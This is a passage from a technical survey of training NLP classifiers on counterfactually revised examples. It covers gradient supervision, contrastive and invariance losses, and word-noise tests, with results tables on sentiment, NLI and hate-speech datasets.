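A linear classifier trained and tested on revised reviews scored 91.2%, compared with 80.0% for one trained and tested on the same number of originals. The gap was smaller for BERT, which scored 90.8% on revised reviews and 87.4% on originals. One plausible reason is that people told to reverse a verdict state the new one more plainly than the original reviewer stated the old one.

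Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues call their model a toy analog and their analysis speculative, and they concede that a gap remains between the model and real text. They offer the model as a useful way to state two different views of what an editor does and to derive predictions that experiments can check.

### Gradient supervision

Models can be trained on revisions without keeping the pairs together, but Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, argue that separating them discards information. An ordinary loss specifies what score a model should give at each training point but not how the score should change between points, and a pair shows the direction in which it should change.

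Let **x** be the vector that represents a negative review and **x**′ the vector for its positive revision. The model's score is *f*, and the gradient ∇*f*(**x**) is the direction in which a small change to the vector would raise the score fastest. Gradient supervision adds this loss:

*L* = 1 − cos(∇*f*(**x**), **x**′ − **x**)

The cosine is 1 when the two directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, so the loss runs from 0 to 2. For a revision from positive to negative, the score should fall, so the target direction is reversed. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus *λ* times the cosine loss.

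The motivation comes from a first-order expansion, which treats the score as a straight line over short distances:

*f*(**x**′) ≈ *f*(**x**) + ∇*f*(**x**) · (**x**′ − **x**)

Because **x** and **x**′ have different labels, the score should change greatly between them. For a gradient of a given length, the change is greatest when the gradient points directly from one to the other. The expansion is accurate only if the two vectors are close, which is more likely when the edit is small.

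The gradient loss can penalize a model even when it labels every film correctly. In the horror film pair, the original has *q* = −1 and *g* = −1, the revision has *q* = +1 and *g* = −1, and the vector between them is (2, 0). A linear model with the score *aq* + *bg* has the gradient (*a*, *b*) at every input. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the model classifies panned and praised films of both genres correctly. It still uses genre, so its gradient loss is 1 − 2/√5, or about 0.11. The loss is zero only when *b* is zero and *a* is positive.

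Training has to compute second-order derivatives because the loss contains a gradient. This takes two extra backward passes through the whole model for each batch of examples. Running the trained model takes no extra computation.

Teney and colleagues tested the method on the film reviews and NLI pairs that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton collected. The table compares accuracy (%) without the revisions, with them, and with both the revisions and gradient supervision. As a control, Teney and colleagues applied the gradient supervision loss to randomly matched examples.

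| Test data | Originals only | With revisions | With gradient supervision | With random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised IMDb reviews | 55.3 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 52.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 78.6 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 47.4 |
| Tweets | 61.0 | 63.1 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 82.8 | 87.4 | 88.8 | 57.4 |
| Revised SNLI pairs | 59.0 | 57.8 | 61.2 | 58.6 |
| MNLI | 46.0 | 42.4 | 46.8 | 45.7 |

For sentiment, most of the improvement came from adding the revisions, and gradient supervision contributed another 0.8 to 2.5 points. For NLI, adding the revisions lowered accuracy, and gradient supervision raised it to slightly above the level reached with the originals alone. But on MNLI, random pairs recovered 3.3 of the 4.4 points, so most of that gain can't come from pairing the examples correctly. The best *λ* was 20 for sentiment and only 0.01 for NLI, which may be why random pairs badly damaged the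 sentiment model but didn't harm the NLI model.

These very simple models averaged the vectors of the first 32 tokens of each text, ignoring word order. Teney and colleagues combined six copies to reduce noise.

Teney and colleagues' third test was visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image by choosing from about 2,000 candidate answers. Such models often guess from the first few words of the question, so they used VQA-CP, a dataset in which the links between those words and the answers differ between training and testing. The dataset had no human revisions, so they masked the parts of an image that people had looked at when answering and marked every answer as wrong for the masked image. They could do this for about 7% of the training examples.

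With a strong model that already used these masked images, gradient supervision raised overall accuracy from 46.0% to 46.8%. The whole gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 61.3% to 64.5%, while accuracy fell slightly on counting questions and on all others. Teney and colleagues warn that scores on yes/no questions vary a great deal, and that random answers can score above 62%. With a weaker model trained only on the remaining questions, the masked images raised accuracy from 43.3% to 45.0%, and adding gradient supervision lowered it to 44.7%. These results provide little evidence that gradient supervision helps with visual questions.

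They also trained a model to list the objects in photographs, using copies from which a program had erased an object. The comparison with random pairs favours the method more here. On erased images with combinations of objects that never occurred in training, gradient supervision raised average precision from 56.0% to 57.7%, compared with 56.1% for random pairs.

### Keeping the features that editors left alone

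By definition, gradient supervision penalizes a model for relying on features that the editor left unchanged, even relevant ones. Suppose a review criticizes both the plot and the acting, and the editor reverses only the criticism of the plot. The vector between the two versions has no component for acting, so a linear model can bring the loss to zero only by ignoring acting as completely as it ignores genre. Later methods try to use the pairs without discarding relevant features that the editor did not change.

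*Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds two losses. One treats the originals and the revisions as separate environments and penalises the model if multiplying all its scores by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce its errors in either environment. A model that uses genre tends to incur this penalty because genre predicts the right label in the originals and the wrong one in the revisions, so the model should be more confident in one set than in the other. The originals also preserve the link between acting and the label, which is weaker in the revisions.

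Fan and colleagues' other loss applies to each pair of original and revised texts. It splits the model's representation of each text into a part that affects the prediction and a part that doesn't, then pulls the pair's non-affecting parts together. They use these parts as a stand-in for spurious features because nobody can directly identify a feature such as genre inside a network. With both losses, average accuracy on unfamiliar reviews rose from 88.4% to 90.1% for BERT and from 91.6% to 93.0% for RoBERTa. On MNLI, the gains were 1.2 and 1.7 points.

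Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, use a contrastive loss, which compares whole representations. For each text, it rewards similarity to texts with the same label and penalises similarity to texts with a different label, including the text's own revision. If *s*₊ is the cosine similarity to one text with the same label and *s*₋ the similarity to each text with a different label, the loss is

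−log [ *e*^(*s*₊/*τ*) / ( *e*^(*s*₊/*τ*) + Σ *e*^(*s*₋/*τ*) ) ]

averaged over the texts with the same label. The constant *τ* controls how strongly the loss separates them. Only the edited words distinguish a review from its own revision, but a review differs from other reviews in many ways. Qiu and colleagues argue that comparing it with both makes the model use a broader range of features.

The argument doesn't show that the additional features will be the right ones. Other reviews differ in genre as well as in acting, and the contrastive loss alone doesn't favor acting over genre, so the revisions in the same batch have to keep the model from relying on genre. The experiments are consistent with these two opposing pressures. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in a batch up to a point, then levelled off or fell slightly, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to ordinary examples outweighing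 the revisions.

They also ran the most thorough comparison of these methods, training each model ten times for sentiment and seven times for NLI. For models trained on the human revisions, the table gives average accuracy (%) over four unfamiliar sentiment datasets and five NLI test sets.

| Training method | BERT, sentiment | RoBERTa, sentiment | BERT, NLI | RoBERTa, NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
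| Pairs shuffled apart, ordinary loss | 86.3 | 87.7 | 52.7 | 63.8 |
| Pairs in the same batch, ordinary loss | 86.6 | 87.8 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
| Gradient supervision | 86.6 | 88.2 | 54.2 | 65.1 |
| Environment and pair losses | 86.3 | 89.0 | 54.8 | 64.7 |
| Contrastive loss, pairs in the same batch | 87.7 | 89.9 | 55.6 | 66.8 |

Gradient supervision worked less well on pretrained models than on simple ones. Its gains here were at most 1.5 points, and with T5, another pretrained model, it lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 86.2% on sentiment and from 63.7% to 63.2% on NLI. Putting each pair in the same batch, with no special loss, did about as well. The loss functions from Fan and colleagues helped T5 with sentiment, but they lowered the NLI accuracy of SBERT, a smaller model, from 51.6% to 47.6%.

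The contrastive loss had the best average in every comparison, but pairing explained only part of its advantage. With BERT, it averaged 87.2% on sentiment and 54.2% on NLI when the pairs were shuffled apart, and keeping them together added 0.5 and 1.4 points. With RoBERTa, a related contrastive method trained on the same number of reviews without revisions reached 89.5% on sentiment, only 0.4 points below the full method. On NLI, the result also depended on leaving neutral examples out of the contrastive loss. Including them lowered BERT's average from 55.6% to 53.9%, probably because neutral pairs have little in common with one another.

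### Pairs that should get the same answer

Recent work often trains on pairs whose edits keep the label. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) does this with images. A pair might show the same digit in two colours or, when the label is hair colour, the same portrait with the gender changed. Each training step first updates the model to make its internal representations of the two images more similar, then updates it on ordinary labelled images. If the model still gives different answers for too many pairs, the method shrinks the ordinary update so that the pair update dominates. The pairs often make up less than 3% of the training data.

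A model could perfectly satisfy the training objective on such pairs by giving every image the same representation. Surner and colleagues therefore add a term that keeps the representations of images with different labels at least a fixed distance apart.

A model may also learn to ignore a whole type of edit, including cases where it matters. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) reports this for networks that carry out algorithms on graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Training taught the networks to keep their answer when someone attached an irrelevant piece to a graph. In one type of network, the rate of unwanted changes fell to between 0.5% and 2%, and performance on unedited graphs stayed almost perfect. But the network also responded less often to attached pieces that did change the correct answer, and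 its response rate fell to 76.9% and 73.9% with two versions of the training objective. A test that used only edits inside the original graph would have missed this problem. Counterfactual revisions can supply the missing training examples, in which the same type of edit changes the correct answer.

All these methods require retraining, which is impossible for someone who uses a large language model through a company's website. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) instead edits the input when the model is used. The method writes a version of the input for each value the shortcut can take, runs the model on every version and combines the predictions. This substantially reduces reliance on the shortcut without labeled training data or access to the model's weights, but the user has to know the shortcut and its possible values in advance.

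## Accuracy on unfamiliar text and the role of the edited words

In the linear model, training on edits slightly lowers accuracy on familiar data but prevents larger losses on other data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton looked for the same pattern in real text by training five kinds of classifier on their film reviews. The simplest, naive Bayes, adds up the evidence from individual words. Their Bi-LSTM, a small neural network that reads a text in both directions, had no pretraining, unlike BERT.

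### Original and revised reviews

The table gives accuracy (%) for the Bi-LSTM and BERT on original test reviews and on their revisions.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 revisions | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,707 edited pairs (3,414 reviews) | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
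| 3,414 originals | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals, 1,707 revisions | 88.7 | 79.5 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

A Bi-LSTM trained on originals did little better than guessing on revised reviews, and BERT's accuracy fell by about 5 points. As with the linear classifier, models trained only on revisions did worse on originals, and training on edited pairs restored accuracy on both kinds of review. Compared with training on an equal number of originals, training on the pairs lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.7 points on original reviews and raised it by 9.0 on revised ones.

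BERT scored 6.8 points lower on revised reviews when trained on 19,000 original reviews than when trained on 1,707 edited pairs. Adding the revisions to the larger set closed most of that gap for BERT but left the Bi-LSTM at 79.5%, compared with 92.0% after training on the pairs alone. Only about one in eleven originals in the larger set has a revision, so a word like "horror" keeps most of its correlation with the label. Naive Bayes, which relies only on such correlations, scored 48.4% on revised reviews even with revisions in its training data.

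A model that fails on revised reviews after training only on originals has probably relied on something the editors left unchanged. Success after training on revisions is harder to interpret, because the same pool of workers, following the same instructions, wrote the revisions for both training and testing. A model can therefore learn how these editors write. BERT could tell original reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model with that ability could treat "horror" as a bad sign in an original and a good sign in a revision, and so do well on both while still relying on genre. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton raise this concern themselves. The revised reviews also seem to be easier to classify.

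### Reviews and tweets from other sources

Unedited text avoids these problems. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton tested the same models on Yelp reviews, tweets and Amazon reviews of products such as cosmetics, appliances and software. Each cell in the table gives accuracy (%) after training on the 3,414 reviews in the edited pairs, followed by accuracy after training on 3,414 original reviews. ELMo is a pretrained model older than BERT.

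| Model | Amazon | Tweets | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (SVM) | 77.1 / 74.7 | 66.5 / 61.2 | 87.6 / 81.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 82.6 / 66.9 | 73.9 / 64.6 | 89.6 / 77.5 |
| ELMo | 78.4 / 79.1 | 70.0 / 69.5 | 87.2 / 82.0 |
| Bi-LSTM | 82.7 / 65.9 | 68.7 / 55.3 | 86.2 / 78.0 |
| BERT | 85.1 / 80.0 | 82.9 / 79.3 | 89.4 / 85.3 |

The edited pairs gave better results in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was ELMo on Amazon reviews, where they lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points, and models without pretraining generally gained more.

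Some of the largest gains depended on test sets with unequal numbers of positive and negative texts, an imbalance that raises the score of a classifier that leans toward the more common label. When Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers, naive Bayes gained 4.3 points on Amazon instead of 15.7. A Bi-LSTM, this time with an added attention layer, gained 2.5 instead of 16.8. BERT gained 3.3 points on Amazon, 10.2 on tweets and 2.3 on Yelp. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because all twelve comparisons in the new experiment favoured the edited pairs.

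### Revised premises and revised hypotheses

The NLI results depend heavily on whether the editor changed the premise or the hypothesis. The table shows BERT's accuracy (%) on original SNLI pairs and on both kinds of revision.

| Training pairs | Original | Revised premise | Revised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,666 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 3,332 with revised premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
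| 3,332 with revised hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| 8,300 originals and revisions | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

With 8,300 training pairs, using revised examples raised accuracy by 20.0 points on revised premises but by only 3.5 points on revised hypotheses. Training on all of SNLI without revisions gave the highest accuracy on revised hypotheses but poor accuracy on revised premises.

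The difference comes from the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses, whose wording can hint at the label. Revising the premise changes the label but leaves the hypothesis unchanged, so any such hint now suggests the wrong answer. When trained on all of SNLI, the Bi-LSTM that saw only hypotheses labelled 69.0% of original pairs correctly but only 15.4% of pairs with revised premises, less than half the accuracy of random guessing.

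That figure follows almost exactly from the design. Each hypothesis appears with two revised premises, one for each label other than the original, and the classifier has to make the same prediction both times. Both predictions are wrong if it predicts the original label, and one is right if it predicts another label. Its accuracy should therefore be (100 − 69.0) / 2, or 15.5%.

The same classifier scored 53.2% on revised hypotheses, well above the 34.6% for always choosing the most common label. Like the original writers, the editors were writing hypotheses to fit a label, and they apparently repeated some of the same habits.

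Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton say that adding revisions lowered the hypothesis-only score on original pairs from 69.0% to 44.0%, but the model that scored 69.0% was trained on sixty times as much data. With equal amounts of data, the score fell by about 16 points.

Teney and colleagues cite these experiments as showing that edited examples are much more valuable for NLI than the same amount of ordinary data. This holds on the revised test pairs, but on the original SNLI test, models trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs scored 4.3 points higher. The revisions brought no comparable benefit on MNLI, which comes from a different source.

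### Sexism and hate speech

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, extended the comparison to sexism and hate speech detection, where a classifier's mistakes can silence people or leave abuse online. For sentiment they used the edited film reviews, and for hate speech the edited texts that Vidgen and colleagues had collected. The sexism data contained only revisions from sexist to not sexist. For example, one editor changed "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport".

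Sen and colleagues kept the training sets equal in size by replacing originals with revisions. Revisions made up half of each sentiment and hate speech set and a quarter of each sexism set, where they were all in the non-sexist class. Not all later work controls for size. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), which tests edits written by language models in several languages, adds the edits to the originals and so doubles the training set. Any gain could therefore come partly from having more examples.

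Sen and colleagues also kept revisions out of every test set, because models trained on revisions tend to do well on them, which would inflate their scores. The unfamiliar data were tweets for sentiment, posts from a 2021 competition on detecting sexism, and tweets about immigrants and women for hate speech. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The first figure in each cell is for training with revisions and the second for training on originals only.

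| Task | BERT, familiar | BERT, unfamiliar | Logistic regression, familiar | Logistic regression, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.81 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.58 |
| Sexism | 0.81 / 0.84 | 0.66 / 0.56 | 0.72 / 0.79 | 0.55 / 0.50 |
| Hate speech | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.72 / 0.92 | 0.57 / 0.49 |

Revisions lowered every score on familiar data and raised every score on unfamiliar data. The linear model predicts this trade-off, although the losses were sometimes larger than the gains. For hate speech, the score of logistic regression, a linear method, fell by 0.20 on familiar text and rose by 0.08 on unfamiliar text.

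BERT improved most on sexism, and all of that gain came from the sexist class. F1 for that class rose from 0.42 to 0.62, while the macro averages imply that F1 for the non-sexist class stayed at about 0.70. The revisions added only non-sexist examples, yet they improved the detection of sexist ones, probably because most of the edits removed a reference to women and so taught the classifier to give such references more weight. Sen and colleagues warn that this can also lead the classifier to flag harmless posts that mention a group.

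Sen and colleagues also tested the classifiers on automatically altered texts whose labels stayed the same. Replacing names of people and places made little difference to any of them. On both sentiment and sexism, replacing words with synonyms lowered BERT's score by 0.04 after training with revisions and by 0.06 after training on originals. The researchers conclude that training with revisions makes a classifier no more fragile, but their hate speech results don't support that, because synonyms lowered the score by 0.08 with revisions and by only 0.02 without.

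### Which kinds of edit helped

Sen and colleagues divided the edits into two groups. Construct-driven edits change words that directly express what the classifier is meant to detect, which they took to be emotional words for sentiment, gender words for sexism and identity terms for hate speech. Construct-agnostic edits change the label in some other way, for example by adding a negation. A program sorted the edits by comparing the changed words with word lists, and it was right for 89 of the 100 pairs the researchers checked by hand.

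By this definition, 98% of the sentiment edits were construct-driven, which left too few others for a comparison. The share was 79% for sexism and 23% for hate speech. For these two tasks, Sen and colleagues replaced 10% to 20% of the training data with construct-driven edits, other edits, or an even mixture of both. Construct-driven edits worked best for sexism, especially when they replaced 20% of the data. The mixture worked best for hate speech, perhaps because a list of identity terms covers only a small part of what makes a text hateful.

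Some automatic methods are now designed to make construct-driven edits. *SALAD* (2025) covers sentiment, sexism and NLI. It gives a language model a list of the words in each text that belong to label-relevant parts of speech, and prompts the model to flip the label with minor changes to such words.

With logistic regression, scores on unfamiliar data improved as revisions replaced more of the originals, up to an equal mixture, which gave the best results. Sen and colleagues suspect that beyond this point the classifier starts to learn cues peculiar to edited text.

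Sen and colleagues compared the words that logistic regression weighted most heavily after each kind of training. After training on originals, these included "script" for sentiment and "football" for sexism. After training with revisions, more of the top words were emotional words, gendered words and slurs. This evidence is somewhat circular, because the same lists define both construct-driven edits and which words count as relevant. Sen and colleagues also tried a second list of 100 words that are common in both sources and informative about the labels in the unfamiliar one. With this list, the advantage of training with revisions was much smaller for sentiment and sexism. For hate speech, training on originals often put more of the listed words near the top.

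### Replacing the edited words with noise

Higher accuracy on a new source doesn't show that the edited words caused it. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton first tried to separate the effect of these words from that of the remaining text by deleting the edited passages from the original reviews and training on what was left. Although that text is compatible with either label, the Bi-LSTM correctly classified 60.2% of intact test reviews, naive Bayes 59.1% and the linear classifier 57.8%, so the unedited words carried some information about the label. BERT scored 49.2%, no better than guessing.

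Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues devised a test of their linear model, in which error in the wording shifts weight to genre and vice versa. If the edited words in a review correspond to the wording and the unedited words to genre, damaging the edited words should lower accuracy most on unfamiliar sources. Damaging the unedited words should lower accuracy on familiar reviews but do less harm, or even help, on unfamiliar ones.

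The researchers take the 1,707 original reviews, without the revisions, and substitute random vocabulary words for some or all of the words that an editor changed. They train a classifier on the altered reviews and test it on intact text. They then do the same with the words the editor left alone, and repeat each experiment five times. The table shows accuracy (%) when they replace every word of one kind.

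| Model | Words replaced | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | Tweets | Revised IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (SVM) | None | 87.8 | 79.9 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 51.8 |
| Linear (SVM) | Edited | 76.7 | 51.5 | 46.5 | 50.1 | 17.1 |
| Linear (SVM) | Unedited | 78.0 | 81.4 | 76.9 | 66.4 | 74.3 |
| BERT | None | 87.4 | 83.7 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 82.2 |
| BERT | Edited | 69.0 | 52.3 | 56.1 | 52.6 | 31.8 |
| BERT | Unedited | 71.3 | 70.1 | 61.8 | 58.7 | 81.0 |

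The linear classifier behaved as predicted. On IMDb, its accuracy fell by 11.1 points without the edited words and by 9.8 without the unedited words, so accuracy on familiar reviews hardly distinguishes the two. On Yelp, its accuracy fell by 28.4 points without the edited words, to the level of guessing, but rose by 1.5 without the unedited words. Amazon reviews and tweets show the same pattern.

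The classifier scored 17.1% on revised reviews, where random guessing would score about 50%. It had learned to predict the label from the words that editors leave alone, and those words appear with the opposite label in the revised reviews.

BERT's results fit the prediction less well. Replacing all the unedited words lowered the model's accuracy on every unfamiliar source. The loss was smaller on Yelp (13.6 points) and Amazon (14.4) than on IMDb (16.1), but larger on tweets (17.7). BERT's accuracy may fall more because the model relies on context, and a review made up mostly of random words provides little. When the program replaced only 10% to 30% of the unedited words, BERT's accuracy on Yelp rose by about 1.5 points.

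Even that small rise is uncertain, because the BERT baseline looks too low. Replacing a tenth of the unedited words appeared to raise accuracy on revised reviews from 82.2% to 92.8%. But replacing a tenth of the words that an automatic method had marked as important raised it just as much, which the theory doesn't predict. The linear classifier's accuracy on IMDb was 57.8% after the edited words were deleted and 76.7% after they were replaced with noise, although both procedures remove the same information. Its accuracy on undamaged data also differs between the two papers, at 80.0% and 87.8%. It is therefore unclear how much information the unedited words carry.

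### Unequal numbers of words

In a film review, the unedited words far outnumber the edited ones, so replacing all the unedited words removes much more text than replacing all the edited ones. This biases the test against the prediction, which makes the linear classifier's result more convincing. Its accuracy on Yelp stayed above the baseline at every level of replacement, from a tenth of the unedited words to all of them. Replacing equal numbers of edited and unedited words would not have changed that result. It could have changed BERT's result, because replacing a moderate share of the unedited words slightly raised BERT's accuracy on Yelp, while replacing a large share lowered it.

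The NLI version of the test is biased in the opposite direction. It uses highlighted words in place of edits, and Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues kept only pairs with at least ten highlighted words so they could add noise gradually. No neutral pair had that many, so the task became a choice between entailment and contradiction. In many of the remaining pairs, most words were highlighted, so replacing them all left little of the text intact.

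The researchers therefore repeated the test on pairs in which the numbers of highlighted and other words were within 30% of each other. The table gives BERT's accuracy (%) in both versions of the test. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Test data | Long highlights: no noise | Highlighted replaced | Others replaced | Similar lengths: no noise | Highlighted replaced | Others replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
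| SNLI | 91.6 | 71.9 | 85.4 | 90.0 | 69.7 | 74.9 |
| Revised premises | 72.7 | 51.4 | 70.4 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 62.5 |
| Revised hypotheses | 84.7 | 53.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 61.8 | 70.8 |
| MNLI, familiar genres | 75.6 | 53.3 | 70.8 | 74.1 | 54.6 | 61.9 |
| MNLI, other genres | 77.9 | 52.5 | 72.8 | 76.1 | 54.4 | 61.1 |

In the first version, noise in the highlighted words lowered accuracy by about 20 points on SNLI and by 21 to 32 on the other test sets. Noise in the remaining words lowered it by 6.2 points on SNLI and by 2.3 to 5.5 elsewhere. In the second version, where the two groups of words were similar in length, the highlighted words still mattered more, but the difference was smaller. On the familiar genres of MNLI, replacing the highlighted words lowered accuracy by 17.5 points more than replacing the others in the first version, and by 7.3 points more in the second. More than half of the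 original difference may therefore have come from the number of words replaced. The second version also gives little support to the idea that noise in the other words does less harm on a new source, since that noise lowered accuracy by 15.1 points on SNLI and by 12.2 and 15.0 on the two MNLI sets.

### Words picked by people and by models

If the words that editors change are special, words picked by an automatic method should not produce the same pattern. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues tried two such methods. One used the attention weights of a Bi-LSTM, which determine how much each word contributes to the network's representation of the text. The other used saliency, which measures how strongly a prediction responds to a small change in a word's vector. The table shows accuracy (%) on Yelp after the program replaced all the picked words or all the others. Without noise, the linear classifier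 scored 79.9% and BERT 83.7%.

| Words picked by | Linear: picked replaced | Linear: others replaced | BERT: picked replaced | BERT: others replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | 51.5 | 81.4 | 52.3 | 70.1 |
| Attention | 75.9 | 74.4 | 68.9 | 57.5 |
| Saliency | 72.2 | 78.6 | 82.7 | 53.1 |

Replacing words reduced both models to guessing only when the editors had chosen the words. With the automatic methods, BERT did worse when it lost the supposedly unimportant words. The 68.9% for attention is probably an unlucky result, because BERT still scored 85.4% with nine tenths of those words replaced.

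The comparison has the same weakness as the NLI test. If a method picks only a few words, replacing them will do little damage whether or not they are the right ones. The results do show that these automatic methods missed many of the words that predict sentiment across sources. In a review that calls a film dull, wooden and a waste of time, a classifier can lose one of those descriptions and still learn from the other two.

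Human highlights gave results closer to those for the editors' choices, though less consistently. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues tested them on an older set of film reviews from 2007, some more than 2,000 words long. Replacing the highlighted words lowered the linear classifier's accuracy by 11.0 points on familiar reviews and 16.9 on Yelp. Replacing the other words lowered it by 14.6 points on Yelp, whereas the same test on the edited reviews had produced a small gain. On familiar reviews, accuracy fell to 50%, according to the full table of results, although the drop reported in the paper's text is much smaller. Longformer, a pretrained model for long texts, lost 26.4 points on Yelp when the highlighted words were replaced and 3.9 when the others were.

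A Bi-LSTM trained on intact text scored 50.5% on Yelp reviews, about what guessing would achieve. It scored 70.0% when every unhighlighted word in its training text was replaced by noise. The highlights evidently marked words that the network could not find by itself among thousands of others.

### What the noise test leaves open

The noise test shows that the words people edit carry most of the information that transfers to new sources. This is not very surprising, because editors of film reviews mostly change words like "worst" and "great", which express an opinion about almost anything. The more distinctive prediction is that the other words reduce accuracy on new sources. The linear classifier's results support this on all three unfamiliar sources, BERT's results support it only in part, and the NLI results hardly support it.

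The test also doesn't directly measure the effect of training on edited pairs, because its training data contains no revisions. Replacing "horror" with a random word removes it, whereas an edited pair keeps it under both labels. Both procedures should weaken the word's association with one label, but a revision also adds new words, such as "gripping", with the opposite label. These added words could improve accuracy even if the unedited words did no harm.

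The test also cannot show whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text, because Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues derive the same predictions from both accounts. The choice of test data matters too, since genre can still help predict the label in a source that closely resembles the training data.

### Training on edits and training on highlights

If highlights mark nearly the same words as edits, they might be just as useful for training. Katakkar and colleagues obtained some large gains with the method that first selects words and then classifies the review from those words alone. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 92.3% for BERT on Amazon reviews and from 79.0% to 94.7% for ELECTRA on Yelp reviews. These gains were larger than any that edited pairs had given a pretrained model on these sources, although the training reviews were different. On tweets, the same method lowered the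 two models' accuracy by 2.0 and 0.8 points.

Vocabulary may explain the difference. About 78% of the words that annotators highlighted in the film reviews also occur in the Yelp reviews, compared with 46% in the Amazon reviews and 31% in the tweets. A classifier given only words that resemble the highlighted ones has little evidence of sentiment when people express their opinions in other terms.

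*A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compared highlights with edits more directly. Annotators highlighted the reasons for the label in a small number of IMDb reviews. A program then made several variants of each review by replacing 5% of the other words with plausible substitutes, keeping the label. After training a model on these, the researchers found the phrases it relied on most by removing phrases and measuring how its predictions changed. People then checked these phrases. If the model had treated the film title "Soylent Green" as a sign of a positive review, the program made variants with other titles. If the model had missed a real reason, the program added the sentence containing that reason as a new training example.

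The table compares this method with edited pairs and with plain reviews, using RoBERTa throughout. SST-2 consists of short passages from film reviews. All figures are average accuracies (%).

| Training data | IMDb | Tweets | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 edited pairs | 92.7 | 70.0 | 80.3 | 91.9 | 90.5 |
| 1,707 originals | 93.2 | 71.2 | 80.2 | 93.7 | 90.3 |
| 100 originals | 88.6 | 78.6 | 80.5 | 92.5 | 89.8 |
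| 100 originals, highlights and 700 variants | 90.8 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 93.2 | 90.5 |

The method based on highlights matched or beat the edited pairs on every unfamiliar source, with far fewer reviews. But most of its 10-point lead on tweets did not come from the highlights, because training on 100 plain reviews already beat the edited pairs by 8.6 points. Lu and colleagues suggest that a small training set reduces overfitting to film reviews. Adding highlights and variants improved accuracy on unfamiliar data by 0.7 to 1.9 points over the same number of plain reviews, which is small compared with the variation between runs.

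Training RoBERTa on the edited pairs gave no clear advantage over training it on the originals alone on any source, even though the pairs contain twice as many reviews. BERT, by contrast, gained consistently from the pairs in the earlier experiments, where the comparison was with a larger set of 3,414 originals. RoBERTa's more extensive pretraining may have left less for the revisions to correct.

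Lu and colleagues also measured how long highlighting takes, which averaged 184 seconds per review, compared with about 300 for revising one. They calculate that their method is almost 28 times as efficient as editing, but the time saved per review accounts for a factor of only 1.6. The remaining factor of 17 comes from comparing 100 highlighted reviews with 1,707 revised ones. They did not train a model on 100 edited pairs, so the experiment can't show whether highlighting a review for three minutes improves a model more than editing it for five.

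## Comparison with ordinary examples of equal number or cost

Adding revisions to a set of seed examples usually improves a model, but so does adding almost any correctly labeled data. Suppose a team has 1,000 labeled film reviews and pays editors for 1,000 revisions, and accuracy on product reviews rises from 80% to 84%. If another 1,000 ordinary reviews would have raised it to 85%, the team gained nothing by choosing revisions over ordinary reviews.

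A fair comparison can hold the number of training examples fixed, so each revision replaces an ordinary example. It can also hold spending fixed, which allows more revisions if they are cheaper than new examples. If both cost the same, the two comparisons are equivalent. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton compared equal numbers of examples for sentiment analysis, and models trained on the edited pairs usually did better on unfamiliar text. Revisions have done less well in matched comparisons on reading comprehension and natural language inference (NLI).

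### Revising BoolQ questions on a budget

Khashabi and colleagues wanted to know whether revision is a cheaper way to build a training set. They took about 4,000 seed questions from BoolQ and had crowd workers edit them to create a dataset of 17,323 questions. Each seed question and its edited versions form a cluster, with a mean of 4.3 questions per cluster and a median of 3.

The workers saw a passage, a question and its answer, and changed the question to flip its answer. They could add or remove up to four terms. They aimed for edits that left a RoBERTa model uncertain, but the model didn't have to answer incorrectly, and some questions never became hard for it. In pilots, people had edited "yes" questions differently from "no" questions, so the workers edited the two types in separate phases.

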